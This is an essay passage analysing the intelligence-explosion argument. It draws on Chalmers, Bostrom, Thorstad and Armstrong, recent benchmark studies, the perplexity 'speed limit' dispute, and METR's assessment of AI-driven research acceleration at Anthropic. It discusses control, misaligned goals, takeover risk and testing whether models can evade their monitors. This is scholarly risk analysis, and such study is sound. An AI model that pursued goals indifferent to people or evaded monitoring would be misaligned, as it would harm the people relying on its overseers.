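Chalmers's definition of measuring a capacity requires only that the numbers come in the right order, although he mentions that one might require more. If order is enough, the first premise is too easy to satisfy. In one series from the previous section, each gain is half the one before, so the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Rescoring the members of that series as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would preserve their order, but on the new scale G would amplify itself without limit.

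The second premise would then fail, if H had its own measure. Later systems would get enormous scores for programming that had hardly improved, and their science would presumably improve just as little. So the argument depends heavily on H and how people measure it. That is arguably an advantage, because people can judge scientific or political success by results they understand, such as diseases cured or treaties kept. The difficult question then becomes which abilities rise together, rather than what intelligence is.

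### Speed

Chalmers's paper does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, but Pigliucci suspected him of equating computing power with intelligence. On that view, Pigliucci remarked, the chess computer Deep Blue would be vastly more intelligent than Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter warned in his contribution to the symposium that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Chalmers agreed, citing his own example of a being that does the Manhattan Project's five years of work in one second. Such a being might have no better ideas than the original physicists but have them about 158 million times faster. By Chalmers's rule it would then be no more intelligent than they were, yet he also described it as many levels beyond people. He proposed distinguishing gains in speed from gains in algorithms and letting people stipulate which count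 as intelligence.

Either kind of gain could matter for the control problem. Chalmers notes that if everything sped up uniformly, those inside might not notice. What matters is therefore an AI's speed relative to the people who would have to spot a mistake and respond to it. But greater speed does not help all abilities equally. A mathematician that runs a thousand times faster can prove theorems roughly a thousand times faster, but a fast thinker would still have to wait for elections and for physical work such as building plants and producing uranium and plutonium, which took up much of the Manhattan Project's time.

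### What language models show about correlations

Researchers can now study whether abilities rise together in machines. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and assumed that

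score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α reflects how narrow the benchmark's range of difficulty is. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searched for the values of C, D and α that best fitted all the scores.

A single number for each model predicted its benchmark scores fairly well. The fit (R², where 1 would be perfect) averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. So something like g seems to exist among language models, at least on the tests that developers use. Ho and colleagues think those tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

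The correlations may arise partly because the abilities improve over the same period. Among children aged five to fifteen, height would correlate strongly with skill at arithmetic, because both increase with age. Newer language models likewise tend to have more computing power and better training methods behind them, which raises most of their scores at once. This is not a problem for Chalmers, since tracking concerns what happens from one generation to the next. But if abilities have risen together because human developers trained for all of them, they might stop doing so in a series of machines that each design the next with narrower aims.

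Ratios between scores on this scale do not show how much more capable one model is than another, because the scale's zero is arbitrarily set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 66% higher than GPT-4's 1.60, but adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would reduce the difference to 9% and leave all the predictions unchanged. The unit is arbitrary too. Epoch AI, the research group where three of the paper's authors work, uses a rescaled version for its public index, on which OpenAI's o3 scores about 147 instead of the paper's 2.51.

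The data also illustrate Chalmers's point about logarithms. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. Ho and colleagues then fitted a formula that converts capability into a time horizon, the time people typically take on tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. By that formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so the same models improved steadily on one scale and exponentially on the other. An abrupt change of pace is less dependent on the choice of scale, because it remains abrupt under any smooth rescaling. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one to April 2024 on the index and reports a smaller one in time horizons that October.

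Ho and colleagues also found models that a single number describes poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, did better than the researchers predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers cite Greg Burnham's finding that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

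By late 2026 there were sharper contrasts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on two tests. Their programming scores were close, at 69.9% and 65.5%, but in controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable scored 64.9% and Astra only 29.8%. Fable's immediate predecessor had scored 27.6% with the robot, and Anthropic said the improvement extended to tasks for which it had never explicitly trained the model. This is some evidence that one ability can improve along with others without anyone aiming for it, although Astra had not made a similar gain with the robot despite programming almost as well.

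Which model ranks higher also depends on the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra did better than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the programming test, but Hindustan Times reports that Gemini scored 53.9% on a test of business workflows and Astra scored 41.4%. Models that tie on an overall index can also differ on particular tasks. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a later Astra, GPT-6.2, scores 62 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Fable 5.2 when Fable runs below its maximum setting. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

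Chalmers suggested that intelligence, depending on how one measures it, might correlate well with a capacity to calculate and less well with wisdom. In a review, thezvi described GPT-6.2 Astra in similar terms, as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's impression of one product, but a system with that combination of abilities could be harder to control than one would expect from a single score.

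### The dispute over perplexity

Comparing AI with people became a practical question in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI tests its models on a held-out snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. On a logarithmic version of the measure, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

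Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, then proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and suggested using perplexity to measure this.

Pachocki argues that perplexity tracks ability, because new abilities keep emerging as it falls, although nobody could tell in advance which ones would appear at which score. He expects more at around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He admits that the measure leaves out improvements that come after the initial training on text, such as learning to reason step by step before answering. It also has an unknown floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, and near the floor he expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.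 This is the problem of scale again, and it is serious for a speed limit, because the largest changes in ability would show up as only small changes in the score.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures he used to compare perplexity with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index:

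| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, yet their index scores differ widely. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on the index, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Perplexity therefore doesn't strictly track ability, and rescaling either measure wouldn't help, because the two models would still be in opposite orders. The two measures might still be loosely related, in that a low enough perplexity might guarantee any given level of ability. But a safety limit must also catch models that become dangerous through something other than better text prediction.

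In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He still thinks perplexity is useful as one measure among several. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Kaplan was also worried that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on it might push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly chosen reward can itself produce misaligned behaviour.

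A limit on how far AI exceeds human ability also requires a scale that includes people. OpenAI's published figures are for its own models, and Ho and colleagues scored 179 models and no humans. People and machines are easier to compare on one ability at a time, because both can attempt the same task. Kaplan's alternatives include narrower measurements of this kind, such as testing directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. For controlling a model, the result may be more useful than a measure of its intelligence.

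## Would self-improvement speed up or level off?

A series of machines that each gain 10% and a series whose gains keep halving begin with the same step, and Chalmers gave little reason to expect the first series. Bostrom's 2014 book tries to supply a reason by looking at the rate of improvement, which he writes as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a company doubles its effort while the work becomes twice as hard, its system improves no faster than before. The equation is nearly true by definition. The dispute is about how the two quantities would change once an AI system did much of the work on its own improvement.

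### Bostrom's eighteen months

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so a quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity. Each doubling takes about half as long as the last, so the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date.

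Bostrom's worked example is hyperbolic. As Thorstad reports it, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9, and the curve goes to infinity at 18. The example starts with a system whose capacity outside developers have been doubling every 18 months by a constant effort. Set their effort at 1 and the system's intelligence, I, at 1 as well, and suppose that the system now adds effort equal to its intelligence. Total optimisation power is then 1 + I. Suppose also that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and equals 1/(kI). Dividing one by the other gives

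dI/dt = kI(1 + I),

where dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence changes. The constant k is ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 a month, which is the value at which developers working alone would double the system's capacity in 18 months. The solution is

I/(1 + I) = ½e^(kt),

with t in months. The left side starts at ½ and is ⅔ when intelligence has doubled, and the right side gets to ⅔ after 7.5 months. However large I becomes, the left side stays below 1. The right side reaches 1 at exactly 18 months, so I has no finite value there. Intelligence passes 1,000 after 17.97 months, so the equation reproduces all three of the reported figures, give or take the rounding.

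Most of the speed-up comes from falling recalcitrance. In the table, the starting point and optimisation power stay the same, and only recalcitrance differs.

| Recalcitrance | Eventual growth | Time to double | Level at 18 months | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Hyperbolic | 7.5 months | No finite value | Just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 10.5 months | 3 | About 13 years |
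| Rises in proportion to I | Linear | 15.4 months | 2.1 | About 2,150 years |

All three systems start out improving at the same speed, twice what the developers managed alone, and in every row the system contributes more and more effort. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only matches the added difficulty, and growth settles to a constant rate. Intelligence would level off altogether only if recalcitrance rose without limit as the system approached some ceiling.

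Bostrom offers several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Once engineers had emulated one brain, they could simplify the emulation or emulate other people's brains. A system could read far more, perhaps the whole Library of Congress, or run on more hardware. A single software insight might be enough, or the system's general reasoning might become good enough to improve its own design. Thorstad accepts that emulation, reading and hardware could each bring a burst of progress, but sees no argument that the burst would last. He thinks the suggestions about software insight and general reasoning merely restate the hope of an explosion. On reading, he replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has taken us only so far. That now looks too dismissive, since language models owe much of their general ability to training on enormous amounts of text. But those gains took years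 and a great deal of human work, which is closer to his picture than to a sudden explosion.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires a very strong assumption about growth, and that people who make this assumption need strong evidence for it. He doesn't argue that an explosion is impossible. Intelligence would have to keep growing fast across several orders of magnitude, and rapid growth often slows well before that. A well-known 1960 model treated world population growth as hyperbolic and predicted that population would be infinite by 2026. The prediction was wrong, and the projection Thorstad cites has population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. This point about the burden of proof affects how much evidence a defender needs, but only his other four reasons are meant to show that AI progress would slow.

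The best documented of these is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor manufacturers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as it had at the start. Using AI researchers would not replenish the supply of easy ideas. Thorstad concedes, however, that they would escape one cause of the decline, which is that human researchers have to master an ever larger body of knowledge before they can add to it.

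Bottlenecks could also slow self-improvement. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process never becomes more than ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He treats physical limits as a separate reason. The best transistors were already only about ten times the diameter of an atom, more energy would overheat the circuits, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Such limits surely exist, but they would have to take effect early to stop an intelligence explosion, and a limit at a thousand times the human level would not ease worries about control.

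His remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent.

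The games are weaker evidence than they look. Players' strength in chess and Go is usually given as an Elo rating, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, points out that Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, which gives the odds that one player will beat another. If a program's Elo rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chalmers noticed the same problem of scale. The "linear gains" therefore partly reflect the choice of a logarithmic scale, though this doesn't mean that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

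### What Moore's law supports

Bostrom uses the history of computing to support the assumption that recalcitrance falls as fast as 1/I. He asks readers to suppose that roughly constant effort had been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, which he says would be "roughly in line with" Moore's law combined with advances in software. If constant effort produces ever larger absolute gains, each unit of gain must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that hardware capacity is a poor stand-in for intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant, since it had to rise eighteen-fold to sustain the doublings. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that on Bostrom's model this would not produce even exponential growth.

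Thorstad is right that the effort needed to double capacity rose eighteen-fold, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the hardware figures alone. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity. Capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which multiplied it about three million times, so the effort per additional unit fell by a factor of more than 160,000. If research effort had grown in proportion to the capacity of the chips, it would have grown far faster than the effort each doubling required, and each doubling would have come sooner than the last.

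So his case against Bostrom depends mainly on intelligence growing more slowly than hardware. If a machine with twice the hardware is only slightly more intelligent, it adds only slightly more to the research, and growth does slow. But twice the hardware can also run twice as many copies of the same machine. A million competent researchers may do far more work than one, even if none of them is more intelligent, and recent models of self-improvement rely on this.

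### When effort outruns difficulty

Economists describe research with an equation due to Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect.

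If AI can do research as well as people can, research labour, L, equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency, A, with which AI software uses it, so L = CA. If computing power stays fixed, the rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour helps more than the shortage of ideas hurts. In semiconductors, β works out to only about a fifth of λ, because three million raised to the power 0.19 is about eighteen.

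This is the main reply to the argument from the pond. Thorstad knows of models that allow for diminishing returns and still produce explosive growth, and he answers that even a small decline in productivity compounds over many cycles. But the growth in labour also compounds, and he gives no argument that the decline must outweigh it. Still, semiconductors are only one industry, and its figures don't show how quickly ideas for AI software will run out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also notes that the model describes an explosion of labour and does not include any increase in intelligence.

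Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether the feedback is strong enough. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, chips or any other outside input, and call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the return to research, or how much faster software efficiency grows than research effort does;
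- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software is more efficient.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. A single low elasticity can keep the product below 1.

With the data available, they calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents came into use is about 9%, or 60% of that threshold, though they think it has been rising.

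This feedback is too weak to cause an explosion, but it could still speed up progress a good deal. Suppose outside inputs alone would have improved software by 1%. The better AI adds another 0.6%, that improvement adds 0.36%, and so on, and the total approaches 2.5%. On the model's assumptions, progress could eventually run two and a half times as fast as it would without AI's help, but only while staff and computing power kept growing. The estimate is very loose. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called the calculation a first draft and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

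### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain helped with the next one immediately. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test the new system before it can do any research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of each cycle of improvement the "generation time", and shows that this matters more than the size of the improvements.

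Bostrom's example changes a lot if improvements reach the next designer only once every six months. If intelligence starts at 1 and grows by 6kI(1 + I) at each step, it is about 4 after 18 months, by which time the continuous version has already gone to infinity. It reaches about 220 after three years and 11,600 after three and a half. This is still an explosion by any ordinary standard, but intelligence is finite at every date because only finitely many steps fit into any period.

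For the curve to reach infinity at a finite date, the generation times must add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, so the curve cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains are. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are enough. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. For example, a measure that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on stays finite at every date, though after a year it would be about 310 times its original size.

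Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero. A system might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but a better training method takes months to try, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to develop. The paper therefore treats it as plausible that progress will begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI takes over more of the work, settle at a much faster exponential pace, and finally flatten out at a ceiling whose height nobody knows.

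This scenario fits much of Thorstad's argument, since growth eventually slows, but it is less reassuring about control. If AI multiplied the pace of human research by ten without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's progress, and the people trying to make the systems safe would have a tenth of the time. Responding to the philosophers' criticisms, the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but safety-relevant changes within a short time as credible. That seems the best reading of the theoretical arguments. Thorstad's target is growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and his five reasons apply much less to a few years of very fast progress.

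### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Adding AI researchers may not produce more research if they all need the same chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Nearly all the rest went to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a released model.

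How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for computing power. If cleverer researchers can learn the same things from fewer or smaller experiments, a fixed stock of chips needn't slow them much. But if each new idea needs its own large experiment, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for computing time. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer this question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Both later worked on Cunningham's paper, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

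A bottleneck could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI might be able to improve only one of them. Progress might be spectacular while AI reduces the computing power needed for that process towards zero. But the other process would still need as much as before, so total efficiency could only double. AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Someone who measured progress during a spurt might easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

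A more capable AI earns more, so its owner can buy more chips, which can loosen these constraints. This loop is slower, but it is already operating. There is also evidence that software can contribute a great deal without this loop. Kaplan wrote in December 2026, in his reply to OpenAI's proposal about perplexity, that improvements in algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These claims are compatible because researchers use chips to find better algorithms. Even if algorithms account for most of the progress, researchers might not have found the same ones with fewer chips.

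### The speed-up at Anthropic

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast. A change of method can cause such an acceleration even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research. Early in the year, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had raised the possibility that the growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration, because companies probably could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at that rate for much more than another year.

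The best evidence about feedback comes from inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could well be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline already includes the first year or so of reasoning models, so the return to slower growth had not happened.

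METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed how uncertain that figure was. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

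Measures of individual productivity give much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had used this figure in July 2026 to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

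Even real gains in labour productivity produce smaller gains in the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that staff who worked four times as fast would speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.75. One would expect such a gap if experiments and computing power were holding researchers back, so a speed-up of this size is compatible with a fairly serious bottleneck.

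In September, Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But growth that fast has to slow before the share reaches 100%, and the tasks that people keep until last may be the hardest to hand over.

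Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", at twice the earlier rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and using it as evidence that the forecast is right would be circular.

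### Does the speed-up answer Thorstad?

Part of the sceptical case now looks weaker. In 2024 a sceptic could say the feedback loop was speculative, but an outside group with access to the data now thinks AI has roughly doubled one company's pace. Thorstad's warning that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth also looks less forceful for the near future. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously obstruct progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work and was not confident in its conclusion.

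But he asked for evidence that fast growth would *last*, and one year can't provide it. His complaint that the Turing example samples a single point on a curve applies here too. In Bostrom's model, the three systems in the table all start at a doubled pace, yet they take anywhere from 18 months to 2,150 years to improve a thousandfold. Staff and computing power were also still growing across the industry, so the doubling doesn't show that AI could keep progress accelerating without that growth. Even feedback half as strong as Cunningham and colleagues require would eventually double the pace.

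The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may also overstate progress on work that can't be scored automatically. METR noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. The case for a steady acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. As thezvi accepts, one could have argued from public models alone that progress jumped once, when the company's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace.

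More measurements of the same kind would help only up to a point. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, no set of returns over a limited range can confirm or exclude an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation, because faster growth at one stage can make up for growth that is too slow at another. Better clues would be whether the feedback is getting stronger with each new model, how short the generation time has become, and how much shorter it could get.

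Anthropic probably has much of this information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had reserved the right to redact it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and it was willing to criticise Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. This is some reason to trust METR's judgement about the bottlenecks, but the public has not seen the evidence for it, which is what Thorstad asked for.

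## Intelligence and moral values

Faster progress would leave people less time to prepare for superintelligence, but they might need little preparation if great intelligence made a machine good. A mind far better than any human at physics might also be far better at ethics and act on what it learned. Philosophers argued about a general version of this question long before computers existed, and Chalmers uses David Hume and Immanuel Kant to represent the two sides.

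On the Humean view, reasoning helps an agent achieve its ends but does not determine them, so a flawless reasoner could want almost anything. Kantians hold that some ends are irrational and that anyone who reasons well enough will give them up. Kant also held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence correlates with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

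Chalmers sees several gaps in the Kantian view. Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, in which case a machine could be highly intelligent without having it. Intelligence might also influence values without improving them. The view is also awkward for anyone who wants control, because a later machine might reject the values its makers gave it as irrational. People may therefore get a good machine only by giving up an obedient one.

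Chalmers sympathizes more with Hume but says he cannot be certain. He accepts that engineers can build systems on Humean lines, with goals kept separate from reasoning about facts and means, at least on a limited scale. But he does not find it obvious that all AI will work this way, that people do, or that this is an effective way to build AI. He thinks a great deal depends on the answer. If Hume is right, a powerful machine could value scientific progress and be neutral about whether people exist, and Chalmers would not expect people to survive alongside such a machine in the long run.

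### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph. A point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. A superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom says "almost" because there are a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

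Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This makes his thesis easier to defend than Hume's view of reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine would do.

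The thesis could therefore be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if believing an act to be wrong always gives some motivation to avoid it, an intelligent agent might have another desire that is always stronger, or might never form the belief. Bostrom adds that a machine's design could be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. These replies seem sound, but a Kantian can accept all of them and still say that such a machine lacks part of what makes a mind rational. Bostrom is willing to let the Kantian use "rational" in that sense.

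### What the argument for risk needs

People who discuss the thesis often confuse three claims: that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, that it would be easy to build, and that somebody is likely to build it. Bostrom claims only that such a superintelligence is possible. In a footnote, he denies that the thesis implies it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people.

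The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, which is weak evidence of what is likely. A few novelists have written books without the letter e, but nobody opening a new novel should expect to find one. The argument for a serious risk requires a substantial chance that people who build superintelligence will end up with a system whose goals are bad for them. It doesn't require the full orthogonality thesis, because even if no superintelligence could care about paperclips, plenty of other goals would be bad enough.

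The danger also depends on how hard it is to give an AI good goals. If every goal were equally easy to install, careful developers could install a good one, and the danger would come mainly from careless or malicious people. The greater worry is that developers trying to install a good goal could easily produce a bad one by accident. Bostrom held a similar view, writing that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand than one with human-like values. This is plausible for goals that programmers write out by hand, but less clear for language models, which learn a good deal about human values from the enormous amount of human writing they are trained on.

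The orthogonality thesis implies only that we can't conclude a machine will be good from the fact that it is extremely intelligent. We have to find out about its goals in some other way.

### Armstrong's defence

Bostrom argued only briefly for the orthogonality thesis. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defended a narrower version at greater length, limited to goals that are not hopelessly complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

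Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that does about as well as any agent could at collecting reward, whatever the reward is for. No real computer could run it, but one can imagine an AIXI-like agent with some goal G, such as making paperclips, trying to design a realistic machine with the same goal. Anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could have goal G must say that even this designer would fail. They must also say that a rich and highly motivated human society could not build such a machine in a million years, and could not achieve G by its own efforts. Armstrong finds this last consequence especially hard to believe. It is also hard to reconcile with history, in which whole societies have pursued pointless or dreadful projects with great skill.

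Armstrong begins his argument about machines that people could build with the range of human goals. Saints, serial killers and conceptual artists all have human-level intelligence, so if people can build human-level AI, they can presumably build it with any of those goals. The range grows if designers give machines, as final goals, things that humans pursue only as means to something else. People with a gun to their heads will work ingeniously at almost anything, and Armstrong suggests building the threat and the threatened reasoner into one system. The part that makes the threat need not be clever, because it only has to measure whether the job is getting done.

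Superintelligence is the hardest case, because the process that produces it might rule out some goals. Armstrong distinguishes two ways this could happen. Under "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Under "convergence", all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would refute the orthogonality thesis but would not be reassuring, since the remaining goals could still include many terrible ones. Convergence would be reassuring only if the goals in the small set were good.

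His neatest argument against convergence involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose whichever best serves G. Together, the two systems would form a superintelligence with goal G. A believer in convergence might reply that any sufficiently intelligent oracle would have a conscience and refuse to help. But then nobody could build a superintelligence that simply answers questions. The ability to predict would also have to vanish whenever someone tried to use it for the wrong end, and it is hard to see what would cause that.

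Armstrong admits that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines that people could build. For those machines, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence barely constrains an agent's goals. He also expects real developers to aim for a narrow range of goals using particular methods, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning to take care. Arguments about what is possible can't establish much more than this.

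### What a moral realist would have to add

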